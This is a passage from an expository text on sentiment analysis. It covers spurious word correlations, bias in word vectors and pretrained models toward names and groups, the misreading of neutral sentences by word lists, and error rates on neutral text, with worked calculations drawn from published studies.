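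The formal definition of sufficiency fits the idea imperfectly. In Eisenstein's toy model, adding "wasn't" to any positive sentence that lacks it makes the sentence negative, and adding it to any negative sentence that lacks it makes the sentence positive. Its probability of sufficiency is therefore 1 for both labels, but in the everyday sense no word can be sufficient for both. In a long review, one added "not" would seldom change the overall label. It works better to say informally that a reader who sees only "wasn't" cannot tell what the writer thinks.

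A developer can correct for an irrelevant word by deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder or balancing its counts, without losing anything the classifier needs. But deleting "not" would make "good" and "not good" identical. Joshi and colleagues observed both effects in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They added two exclamation marks to some examples as an irrelevant cue, and found that removing the network's internal record of them hardly affected its accuracy. When they removed its record of how many words the two sentences shared, which is often needed for the answer, accuracy fell sharply. They did not run these experiments on sentiment, but negation should behave like the shared words, because its effect also depends on the rest of the text.

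When a classifier needs a word like "not" to judge sentiment, having equal numbers of positive and negative texts with that word is not enough. A collection could be balanced in this way and still have too few sentences like "not bad at all" for the classifier to learn how "not" combines with other words.

Irrelevant words and words like "not" also need different tests. To test an irrelevant word, the tester swaps it and expects the same score. To test "not", the tester has to keep it and vary the other words, as in "not good" and "not bad". The result is harder to interpret because the new words may cause the classifier's errors. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but one did not follow from the other. RoBERTa got 93.6% right on one set and 56.2% on the other, which used constructions that were rare in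 its training data. A tester with only one of these sets would have badly misjudged how much the model relied on shared words.

### "Spielberg", "Mexican", "not" and "old"

The table applies the three criteria to four words, assuming that each has skewed counts in the training data.

| Word | Spurious for Gardner and colleagues? | Does the correct label survive a swap? | Type in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues |
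|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | Yes | Almost always | Irrelevant |
| Mexican | Yes | Usually | Irrelevant in most sentences |
| not | Yes | Often not | Needed but not sufficient |
| old | Yes | Depends on the sentence | Irrelevant in some sentences, needed in others |

The criteria agree on "Spielberg", and they agree on "Mexican" except in the few sentences that use the word to make a comparison. Joshi and colleagues mention a review that puts a film on a similar level to *Titanic*. Replacing *Titanic* with a notorious flop reverses the opinion. Similarly, "The curry at this Thai restaurant tastes Mexican" is probably a complaint, but replacing "Mexican" with "Thai" turns it into mild praise.

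In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that detect abusive comments. One rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, which is plainly a fault. But "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" arguably deserve different scores, because people use only the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Forcing their scores to be equal could leave the more vulnerable group less protected, so they require equal scores only where the labels should be equal.

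The criteria conflict most clearly over "not", but in practice the classifier needs the word and must learn how it combines with others.

"Old" is harder because its role changes from sentence to sentence. In "The bread was old", it is the complaint, and replacing it with "fresh" would turn the sentence into praise. In "It was lovely to see my old friend", it is affectionate. "My old neighbour lives upstairs" is a neutral statement, and replacing "old" with "young" should leave it neutral. If most reviews containing "old" are complaints about bread, batteries or jokes, a classifier that gives the word one fixed weight will also lower the score of the sentence about the neighbour. Deleting "old" from the vocabulary would fix that error, but the classifier would then miss the complaint about the bread.

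Díaz and colleagues, in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2019), tested 15 sentiment models and found significant age bias in many of them. But even careful swaps of age words can change more than the age. *BTC-SAM* (2025), which uses language models to write test sentences, includes a pair in which a European tour gives "a new lease on life" to an elderly man in one sentence and a teenager in the other. The phrase suggests recovery after a decline, which fits the elderly man but is puzzling for the teenager. Both sentences are probably still positive, but if a model scores them differently, the cause could be age bias or the odd wording.

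Other adjectives raise the same difficulty without involving prejudice. "Boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, do not consider that link spurious, because the word directly affects the label in both cases. The weight learned from books would simply be wrong for kitchen appliances.

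### What a tester has to know

People can often agree on clear cases. Wang and Culotta asked two annotators whether a word, all else being equal, should help to determine a sentence's label. They agreed on 96% of the words, and most disagreements involved slang or abbreviations. Among the labeled words with strong weights, 90 of 264 from film reviews and 119 of 219 from Kindle reviews were spurious.

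That agreement is less reassuring for a word like "old", because the annotators had to choose one answer for each word. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is favourable in a remark about someone who tells funny jokes but unfavourable in "This movie is a joke". They also note that a standard list of opinion words lacked "typo", which is a real complaint in a review of an electronic book. Someone would have to know what readers expect from a book to include it.

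A tester also needs to decide what the score is for. If it is used to guess a review's star rating from the first ten words, "Spielberg" is legitimate evidence. The same link is spurious, however accurate, if the score is supposed to report what the writer expressed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the general point that a correlation can be real outside the dataset and still be spurious for a given task. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to the analyst to decide whether a film's genre may influence its predicted rating.

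For each sentence, the tester must know whose opinion the score should capture and what it is about, and must check that a swap doesn't change that opinion. Changing "Mexican" to "Indian" works in "The Mexican restaurant opens at six" but not in "The Mexican restaurant had authentic tacos". Sometimes one swap requires another, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "Christians go to church", whose natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Plain factual sentences are the safest place to start, because it is usually clear that both versions should be neutral.

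A program that gave every text a score of 0.5 would be useless, but it would pass any test that only swaps words that shouldn't affect the score. Feder and colleagues therefore distinguish these invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make a small edit that should reverse the label. For a restaurant classifier, the tester could change "pizza" to "sushi" and expect the same score, then change "was delicious" to "wasn't delicious" and expect a much lower one.

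## How word vectors and pretrained models carry attitudes towards names and groups

Skewed counts give a word a false polarity only if the word appears in the labelled texts. A classifier that uses word vectors can also give a polarity to a word missing from those texts, because the vectors reflect how people write about names, nationalities and groups in a separate, much larger body of text.

### Scoring a word that nobody labelled

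Suppose each vector has only two numbers (real ones often have 300), and training on labelled opinion words has produced weights of 5 and 1. A word's score is then

score = 5 × (first number) + 1 × (second number)

and the formula from Jurafsky and Martin's example converts it into a probability.

| Word | In the labelled data? | Vector | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | Yes, as positive | (0.8, 0.3) | 4.3 | 0.99 |
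| awful | Yes, as negative | (−0.7, 0.4) | −3.1 | 0.04 |
| superb | No | (0.7, 0.2) | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| Italian | No | (0.3, 0.9) | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Mexican | No | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.1 | 0.48 |

The program gets "superb" right because the word's vector lies close to that of "excellent". The same arithmetic separates "Italian" from "Mexican". In this invented example, both words have a large second number because they occur near the names of dishes and countries. Their first numbers differ, as they might if web pages mentioned Mexicans in stories about crime more often than they did Italians. Every label in the training data is correct, and balancing the data would not help, because neither word appears in it.

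### The word-association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced the test's reaction times with distances between word vectors. *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

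They measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word w, the association is

s(w) = (average cosine with pleasant words) − (average cosine with unpleasant words)

To compare two equally large sets of words, X and Y, the test divides the difference between their averages by the standard deviation of s over all the words in both sets:

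d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s in X and Y together)

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used GloVe, a set of word vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size (d) of 1.50 out of a possible 2. First names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans were, with d = 1.41. At that value, the group a name belongs to accounts for about half of the variation in the names' associations.

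The test compares only two groups at a time, and its d value cannot be converted into a number of wrong labels. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used it to make a testable prediction, that a program that rated film reviews by adding up such associations would give a review a lower score when the actors or characters had African American names.

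### A classifier trained only on opinion words

In July 2017, Robyn Speer built a very similar program for ConceptNet's tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, which deliberately takes the most ordinary option at every step. Speer helped develop ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge about words.

Speer downloaded GloVe vectors for about 1.9 million words and a well-known list of positive and negative English words. A linear classifier trained on 90% of the listed words labelled 95.0% of the rest correctly. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its predicted probabilities of being positive and negative, so a word equally likely to be either scores 0. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

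| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Each of these scores is an average over the words in a sentence, which makes the differences between individual words look smaller than they are. The program splits each food sentence into six words, counting the "s" of "Let's" as one, so a gap of 1.65 between two averages means that "Italian" and "Mexican" are 9.9 apart. That is slightly more than the gap between "world-famous" (6.91) and "undecided" (−2.82). "Emily" and "Shaniqua" are 10.8 apart.

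The score of a single sentence is harder to interpret, because 0 isn't neutral in practice. "This example is okay" gets 2.80. The Mexican food sentence scores closest to 0 of the three, so someone who saw only that score might think the program had handled it well. The fault becomes visible when changing the nationality changes the score. Speer had seen the same problem in earlier work on restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

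A few sentences might not be representative, so Speer also scored 153 first names from lists of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim names. The F statistic divides the variation between the groups' averages by the variation among names within a group. If the groups differed only by chance, F would be around 1. With GloVe, F was 13.0, and the group accounted for 21% of the variation in the names' scores. Some of the remaining variation has little to do with people, because the program converts names to lower case and so gives "Frank" the same vector as the adjective "frank".

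Speer then repeated the procedure with two other sets of vectors. Word2vec was trained on Google News articles, which one might expect to be more even-handed than the open web. Numberbatch is ConceptNet's own set, and its developers adjust it to remove some racist and sexist associations.

| Vectors | Accuracy on held-out opinion words | F for the four groups of names | Probability of so large an F by chance |
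|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.0000001 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.000000007 |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.012 |

If all 153 names were in Numberbatch, an F of 3.8 means the group still accounted for about 7% of the variation. Speer says that using Numberbatch reduces the problem but does not solve it.

### Whether less bias costs accuracy

Speer concludes from the table that "there is no trade-off" between fairness and accuracy. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had written a year earlier that corrections to the vectors "will necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy". They argued that a program needs information about the world, including its inequalities. A historian inferring from old job advertisements whether men or women did a job needs the same associations that would be harmful in a hiring tool. They preferred to leave the vectors alone and correct what a program does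 with them.

For sentiment, Speer has the better argument. A first name isn't evidence of whether the writer is pleased, so removing its polarity removes no useful information. The table is weaker support than it looks, though, because Numberbatch differs from GloVe in its sources as well as in the adjustment, and better sources could account for the extra accuracy. Comparing the same vectors with and without the adjustment would isolate its effect. The accuracy test also consists of single opinion words, so it can't detect damage to other uses of the vectors. And ConceptNet's developers use these lists of names to check for bias when they build the vectors, so the improvement may be smaller for names they don't check.

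Adding a few more labels may not fix the problem. The word list in the tutorial contains no neutral words. Speer tried adding 800, with a strong weight on predicting "neutral", and reports that the results hardly changed. Speer gives neither figures nor the list of added words, so it isn't clear why. One possibility is that neutral examples mainly correct the scores of words with similar vectors. In that case, adding words such as "table" and "Tuesday" would have little effect on the score for "Shaniqua".

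### Measuring how unevenly negativity falls on groups

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned Speer's kind of experiment into a measure that covers any number of groups at once. They train a linear classifier on the same list of opinion words and take a set of t neutral identity terms, such as nationalities. For each term k, the classifier gives a probability f(k) that the term is a negative word. Dividing by the total turns these probabilities into shares:

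pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / (f(k₁) + f(k₂) + … + f(kₜ))

In a fair set of vectors, every term would have the same share, 1/t. The measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias or RNSB, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the equal ones, a standard way to express how far one distribution is from another:

RNSB = sum over all terms of pᵢ × ln(t × pᵢ)

Take three nationalities with probabilities of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.40. The total is 1.60, so the shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25:

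RNSB = 0.50 × ln(1.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.75) + 0.25 × ln(0.75) = 0.203 − 0.072 − 0.072 = 0.059

Equal shares would give 0. The maximum for three terms is ln(3), or 1.10, which occurs when one term has the entire share.

Because the measure uses only shares, it doesn't reflect how negative the classifier rates the terms overall. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 also give 0.059, although the classifier rates all three words as almost certainly positive. If all three probabilities are 0.90, the score is a perfect 0, even though the classifier would label all these neutral words negative. A tester also needs the neutral error rate, because RNSB measures only unequal treatment.

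| Vectors | RNSB for national origin | RNSB for religion |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ConceptNet | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Sweeney and Najafian describe ConceptNet's vectors as an order of magnitude less biased than the other two. The gap is that large for national origin, but for religion the word2vec figure is only about 3.5 times ConceptNet's. The results still partly ease the worry that ConceptNet's developers had reduced bias only for the first names on their own lists, because the comparison used nationalities and religions instead.

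The two experiments rank the other two sets in opposite order. Word2vec had the larger group differences in Speer's test of names, but GloVe's RNSB for nationalities is more than three times word2vec's. The experiments used different words and different measures, and RNSB is very sensitive to ratios between small probabilities, which barely affect F. A developer who chose vectors based on only one of the tests could easily pick the wrong set for the task.

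### From fixed vectors to fine-tuned networks

GloVe gives "Mexican" the same vector in every sentence, whereas BERT's vector for the word depends on the context, and fine-tuning changes how BERT computes it. The associations BERT learned in its first training, called pretraining, could therefore fade or carry over into the finished classifier. Researchers call this carryover bias transfer.

Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023), in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, looked for the same associations before and after fine-tuning. They compared 93 conditions that are stigmatised in the United States, including depression, poverty and a criminal record, with 29 that are not, such as being married. Six pretrained networks filled in a missing word in sentences about situations such as renting a room to someone with depression. The researchers rated the 445 different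 words the networks produced, and those expressing a negative attitude were on average 21 percentage points more probable for the stigmatised conditions.

They then gave four finished sentiment classifiers sentences such as "They are people who have depression". The classifiers tended to give negative labels to the same conditions for which the networks had produced negative words, with a correlation of 0.79 across the 122 conditions.

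That correlation is strong, but it pools all the networks and classifiers, so, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show bias passing from any particular network to its classifier. Some of the conditions, such as lung cancer, are bad news in any text, so two unrelated programs would probably agree about them. Matching each classifier with the network beneath it gives rather different results. Each gap in the table is the difference between stigmatised and other conditions.

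| Pretrained network | Gap in negative words | Classifier built on it | Gap in negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.28 | SiEBERT | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.22 | Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.58 |
| BERTweet-base | 0.20 | BERTweet sentiment | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT | 0.10 | DistilBERT SST-2 | 0.65 |

The network with the smallest gap underlies the classifier with the largest, the DistilBERT model that gave the film shot in Afghanistan 0.08, and the network with the largest gap underlies the classifier with the smallest. The two columns use different scales, and four pairs are too few to support a rule, but this order would be unlikely if pretraining decided the outcome. The labelled data may matter more, since SiEBERT learned from several collections of reviews and DistilBERT SST-2 from film reviews alone.

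### Removing one source at a time

Steed, Panda and colleagues tested that directly in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), though for classifiers that detect toxic comments and predict people's occupations, not for sentiment. They altered the RoBERTa network before fine-tuning and checked whether the finished classifier changed. One alteration removes the part of each word's vector that lies along directions associated with gender. Even at fifty times the standard strength, it left the pattern of errors across occupations almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96.

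In a test of toxicity classification, researchers counted how often a classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". A 10% rise in a term's share of toxic mentions in the labelled comments was associated with 6.3% more false alarms. A large rise of one standard deviation in the pretrained network's negativity towards the term was associated with only 3.7% more.

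Pretraining may still matter, although the results so far suggest that a developer should worry only about the labelled data. Steed and colleagues also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the labelled data, and trained some networks without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between each version's pattern of false alarms and the ordinary classifier's.

| | Labelled comments mention the terms | All such comments removed |
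|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| No pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Pretraining or the labelled comments alone can reproduce much of the pattern, which disappears only when both sources are missing. This makes sense if people use "gay" as an insult both in the comments and on the web pages used for pretraining. Cleaning up one source leaves the same association in the other. The pretrained association therefore matters most for words that the labelled data lacks. In Speer's experiment, for example, "Mexican" got its low score from the vectors alone. The correlations show which terms fare worst but give little indication of how large the errors are.

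*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more success with a different method. It first trains a network on one task with an added penalty for bias, then fine-tunes it on another task without the penalty. The reduction in bias carried over to the second classifier. This result is compatible with that of Steed and colleagues because the method that failed for them only subtracts a component from the network's word vectors, while this one retrains the network itself.

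### Evidence from sentiment classifiers

Two studies compare sentiment classifiers that share their labelled data but differ in pretraining, and their results conflict. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) trained word-count classifiers and pretrained networks on the same Amazon reviews in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They changed only the person in sentences such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and compared the classifiers' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The word-count classifiers were more biased in every language. In German, their ratings often changed from the most positive to the most negative when the sentence mentioned a minority, while the pretrained network's ratings changed less.

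Pretraining can evidently reduce false polarity as well as add to it. When a word appears thousands of times in the pretraining text, the classifier can depend less on the few labelled reviews that happen to contain it.

The text used in pretraining also affects bias. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) kept the labelled reviews in each language but replaced the network pretrained on that language with one pretrained on many. This usually increased the bias, and the German classifier began to give the lowest possible rating to sentences about minorities. Since the labelled reviews were the same, the change must have come from the pretrained network. It may have absorbed hostile text in other languages, or the mixing of languages may have made it less reliable for German. The researchers then replaced the labelled reviews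 with English ones, which increased bias more than changing the network had for gender in Chinese and migrants' names in Spanish.

### What is still in dispute

General instruction-following models are often used to classify sentiment without being fine-tuned for it, so no labelled reviews can overwrite what they learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four such models, including Llama 3, on deciding which of two workers a pronoun referred to, with and without an instruction to perform the task. Each model linked nearly the same occupations with men or women in both conditions, with correlations of at least 0.94. The associations also closely matched before and after models were trained to follow instructions.

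A high correlation can still accompany a large improvement. On sentences with only one correct reading, the bias of the smaller Llama 3 model fell from 27.7% to 7.3% once it was given an instruction. The ranking of occupations persisted even though most of the error disappeared. The correlations were also lower for groups more relevant here, as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation in a question-answering task. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause, and none of their tasks was sentiment classification.

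*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers better evidence about cause, but it measures cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, rather than attitudes towards groups. It combines different pretrained models with different sets of instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Attitudes towards groups may behave in the same way, but developers often write instruction data specifically to suppress them, which could weaken the parallel.

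Reviews still disagree about how much bias passes from pretrained models into fine-tuned ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that biases tend to carry over and that correcting them before fine-tuning is known to help. *From Global to Local* (2025), which studies a model that links images with text, lists conflicting results, including work on vision models where pretraining mattered only if the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased. The toxicity experiment fits that condition well. Some of the disagreement may also come from how bias is measured. Many studies use one test before fine-tuning and an unrelated one afterwards, and a weak correlation between the two can mean only that they measure different things.

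In a more decisive experiment on sentiment, a researcher would remove every mention of certain nationalities from a large set of labelled reviews, fine-tune several pretrained networks on what remains, and then use them to score plain statements such as "The company is Mexican". If the networks' associations before fine-tuning predicted which nationalities got the lowest scores, little of the difference in scores could come from the labelled data.

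## How scoring words without their context misreads neutral sentences

A classifier can score every word sensibly and still misread a sentence. "Condemned" is usually a negative word, but "Gavin Elementary School was condemned in April 2004" only reports that officials declared a building unfit for use. Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann (2009), in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity*, use this sentence to distinguish a word's prior polarity from its contextual polarity. The prior polarity is the value that a list of opinion words would give it. The contextual polarity is the polarity of the phrase it appears in, as understood from the whole sentence.

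### Opinion words in neutral use

Wilson and colleagues used news articles in which earlier researchers had marked every expression of opinion, emotion or belief. Three annotators labeled the contextual polarity of about 20,000 expressions. In a trial on 447 expressions, two of them agreed on 82%.

The researchers also had a list of more than 8,000 words, 93% of them marked positive or negative. The simplest classifier assumes a word always keeps its listed polarity. It was right for 48% of a sample of 3,761 word occurrences.

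| Polarity in the list | Occurrences | Neutral in use | Same polarity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,347 | 784 (58%) | 371 (28%) |
| Negative | 1,373 | 698 (51%) | 622 (45%) |

Words listed as positive were used neutrally twice as often as they were used positively. Of the classifier's errors, 76% were opinion words used neutrally, and only 11% were reversals, such as a positive word in a negative phrase. Negation rules, the usual refinement of a word list, therefore address the less common error.

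Some neutral uses of sentiment words are names, like "Trust" in "National Environment Trust". Others depend on the topic or the grammar. "Fever" is unlikely to express an attitude in a medical article. "Polluters" just identifies some companies in "Polluters may operate if they have a permit", but it is an accusation in "You are polluters".

Wilson and colleagues then trained classifiers to decide whether each occurrence of a listed word was neutral or expressed a sentiment. The classifiers used about thirty features, including the word itself, the parts of speech around it, its grammatical role in the sentence, the number of other listed words nearby and the topic of the article. The best classifiers got 76.5% of 26,729 occurrences right, compared with the 63% they would have got by labelling every occurrence neutral.

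Context contributed surprisingly little to that result. Classifiers of the same types that were given only the word itself were 74% to 75% accurate. The plain word list, judged on the same neutral-or-not question in the smaller sample, was right 54% of the time. The samples differ, but most of the improvement over the list seems to have come from learning how journalists usually use each word, and only about two points from the surrounding sentence. One of the two best classifiers also missed many real expressions of sentiment, recognising only 58% of them compared with 87% of the neutral uses.

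Neutral uses also make positive and negative uses harder to identify. F1, a common measure, scores a classifier on each label by combining recall, the share of the label's true cases that the classifier finds, with precision, the share of cases it gives that label that are correct. When the researchers removed all neutral uses by hand, one classifier had an F1 of 0.89 for negative words and 0.76 for positive ones. When a classifier of the same type had to identify neutral uses too, the figures fell to 0.60 and 0.49.

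### Four neutral sentences and a complaint

Suppose a word list gives "awful", "damage", "failed", "fever", "robbery" and "theft" a value of −1 and "praised" a value of +1. A program can score a sentence by adding up the values of its words, or by dividing that sum by the number of words so that long texts don't get extreme scores.

| Sentence | Sum | Average per word |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not cover theft or damage | −2 | −0.25 |
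| The senator praised the treaty on Tuesday | +1 | +0.14 |
| The nurse records each fever every hour | −1 | −0.14 |
| The film is about a failed robbery | −2 | −0.29 |
| The soup was awful | −1 | −0.25 |

Only the last sentence, the complaint, expresses the writer's opinion. The insurance clause has the same average score as the complaint, and the film plot has a lower one, so no cut-off could separate the complaint from the neutral sentences.

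A negation rule can give the insurance clause a different wrong score. Wilson and colleagues count a word as negated if a negation appears among the four words before it. If a program reverses the score of every such word, "theft" and "damage" become +1 each, and the clause gets a positive score. But "not" applies to "cover", and a statement of what the policy does or does not cover is factual. Negation words can also strengthen an opinion, as in "not only good but amazing".

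The right score for the sentence about the senator depends on whose opinion is being measured. "Praised" expresses the senator's attitude. Wilson and colleagues mark such expressions as positive because they record the attitudes of the people in the news as well as the writer's, but someone measuring the newspaper's own tone would call the sentence neutral. Wilson and colleagues also point out that "failed to defeat", in a sentence about Israel and Hezbollah, is bad news for one side and good news for the other.

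A word list for medical texts could leave out "fever", which would correct the score for the third sentence. The same fix would not work for the film plot, because "failed" and "robbery" have their ordinary, unpleasant meanings there.

### "Negative" words in company reports

Finance researchers use word lists to measure the tone of company reports, and many took their negative words from the Harvard dictionary, a list developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the negative word count came from words that are not usually negative in a financial report. "Tax", "costs" and "capital" were among the most frequent. The list also counted "vice", which usually appeared in the title "vice-president", and "board",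 which usually meant a board of directors.

Words like "tax" appear in nearly every report, so they mostly blur the differences between companies. Words tied to one industry cause a bigger problem. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and "cancer" was the tenth most common in those of drug companies. In one mining company's 1999 report, "mine" accounted for more than a quarter of the negative count. A researcher comparing industries could wrongly conclude that mining companies are pessimistic because their reports often use the word "mine". Loughran and McDonald warn of such "spurious correlations", which arise here without any training data.

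The researchers compiled a list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. On average, these made up 1.39% of the words in a report, compared with 3.79% for the Harvard list. They tested both lists against share prices over the four days from each filing, assuming that a gloomy report should lower them. Companies whose reports contained more words from the new list tended to have lower returns, though the correlation was very weak (−0.021). The Harvard list showed no such relationship. Many things besides tone move share prices, so the test is a poor measure of how often either list classifies a sentence correctly.

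The 73.8% also rests on Loughran and McDonald's own judgement of words, not sentences. "Loss" counts as negative even in a heading such as "Profit and loss statement". They defend this for some words, arguing that "felony" remains negative in a phrase about an overturned conviction. The new list therefore has better prior polarities for one kind of text but still ignores context. Better prior polarities may capture much of the available improvement, judging by the news articles, where a word's usual use mattered far more than the surrounding sentence.

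Loughran and McDonald also tried giving less weight to common words. Part of their formula multiplies each word's contribution by

ln(N / n)

where N is the number of reports and n is the number that contain the word. A word in every report gets a factor of 0, a word in 90% of them gets 0.11, and a word in 1% gets 4.6. With this weighting, the two lists gave similar results. It largely removes "tax" from the score, but it can't be relied on to remove "mine", which is common in one industry and rare elsewhere.

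Diction, a program that scores texts from word lists, has a problem similar to the Harvard list's. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) judged that about 83% of its optimistic words and 70% of its pessimistic words in company reports were probably misclassified. "Not" and "no" alone made up more than 45% of the pessimistic count.

Plisiecki and colleagues have proposed word lists as a politically neutral alternative to trained classifiers, and a list can leave out politicians' names. But texts about a party that campaigns on crime and taxes might still score lower than texts about one that campaigns on family holidays, whatever the writers think of either party.

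### Why a classifier needs neutral examples

A classifier can learn that "fever" and "Monday" are often neutral only if its training data includes neutral texts. When every training text is either positive or negative, the probabilities of the two labels must add up to 1, so anything that makes the positive label less likely makes the negative label more likely. The best score for a neutral text would be 0.5, but training never rewards that score because no training text is neutral.

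In the earlier example of 1,000 posts that mention "Monday", 40 were positive, 60 negative and 900 neutral. Suppose that "unbelievable" appears in 40 positive posts, 60 negative ones and only 5 neutral ones. If the training data leaves out the neutral posts, the two words have identical counts, and naive Bayes gives both a weight of −0.41. Including the neutral posts lets the classifier learn that 90% of posts with "Monday" are neutral, compared with 5% of posts with "unbelievable". "Monday" reveals almost nothing about the writer's opinion, while "unbelievable" signals a strong opinion whose direction depends on the rest of the post.

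Koppel and Schler (2006), in *The importance of neutral examples for learning sentiment*, argued for training on neutral texts when most researchers used only positive and negative ones. They found that classifiers trained without neutral examples could not classify neutral texts accurately. Adding neutral examples also made it easier to tell positive texts from negative ones, perhaps because the classifier no longer gave words like "Monday" the same weight as real opinion words. An earlier paper, *Using neutral examples for learning polarity* (2005), reports better results on two collections.

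Neutral examples do not fully solve the problem. Speer's 800 neutral words hardly changed the scores in the ConceptNet tutorial, and a classifier that has learned to recognise neutral tweets may not recognise neutral comments on another site.

### How instructed language models label neutral posts

A language model instructed to label texts can in principle use the whole sentence, but it has also learned which words tend to appear together. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral even though "cause" often appears with words such as "damage" and "restore" with words such as "peace".

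In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such associations lead models to misread neutral posts. They collected human-labelled neutral texts, comprising 7,323 tweets from SemEval-2017 and 12,748 Reddit comments from GoEmotions. They asked five language models to classify the texts as −1, 0 or 1 for negative, neutral or positive. They used six prompts, combining two wordings with three label orders, and varied the setting that controls how random the answers are.

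The comparison also includes a RoBERTa classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned on SemEval tweets. For each model, the table gives the percentage of neutral texts labeled positive, the percentage labeled negative, and their sum, which is the model's neutral error rate.

| Model | Tweets: positive | Tweets: negative | Tweets: error rate | Reddit: positive | Reddit: negative | Reddit: error rate |
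|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 17.1 | 54.5 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 75.7 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 10.6 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 90.2 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 86.2 |

Picking one of the three labels at random would give an error rate of 66.7%. Of the five instructed language models, only GPT-4 Turbo did better than that, and only on the tweets. The choice of prompt made little difference, typically changing results by 4 to 6 points.

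RoBERTa had learned from labelled neutral tweets and made far fewer errors on them, but its error rate doubled on Reddit comments. A similar network trained on GoEmotions itself got 21% of the neutral comments wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hides associations learned in pretraining, and that these return when the text is unfamiliar. RoBERTa may also have learned how one group of annotators used the word "neutral", and then been tested on labels from a group that used it differently.

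### Opposite trends from the same model

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Of 1,000 neutral tweets, Llama would label 492 positive and 265 negative, a net lean of 22.7 percentage points toward positive. Of 1,000 neutral Reddit comments, it would label 261 positive and 520 negative, a net lean of 25.9 points toward negative. A researcher comparing the two sites would find a gap of almost 49 points in net sentiment, even though none of the texts express an opinion.

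Errors like these can also create a trend over time. Suppose a monthly sample of neutral posts is 80% tweets and 20% Reddit comments in January, and the shares are reversed by December. Llama's lead for positive labels would be

January: (0.8 × 22.7) − (0.2 × 25.9) = +13.0

December: (0.2 × 22.7) − (0.8 × 25.9) = −16.2

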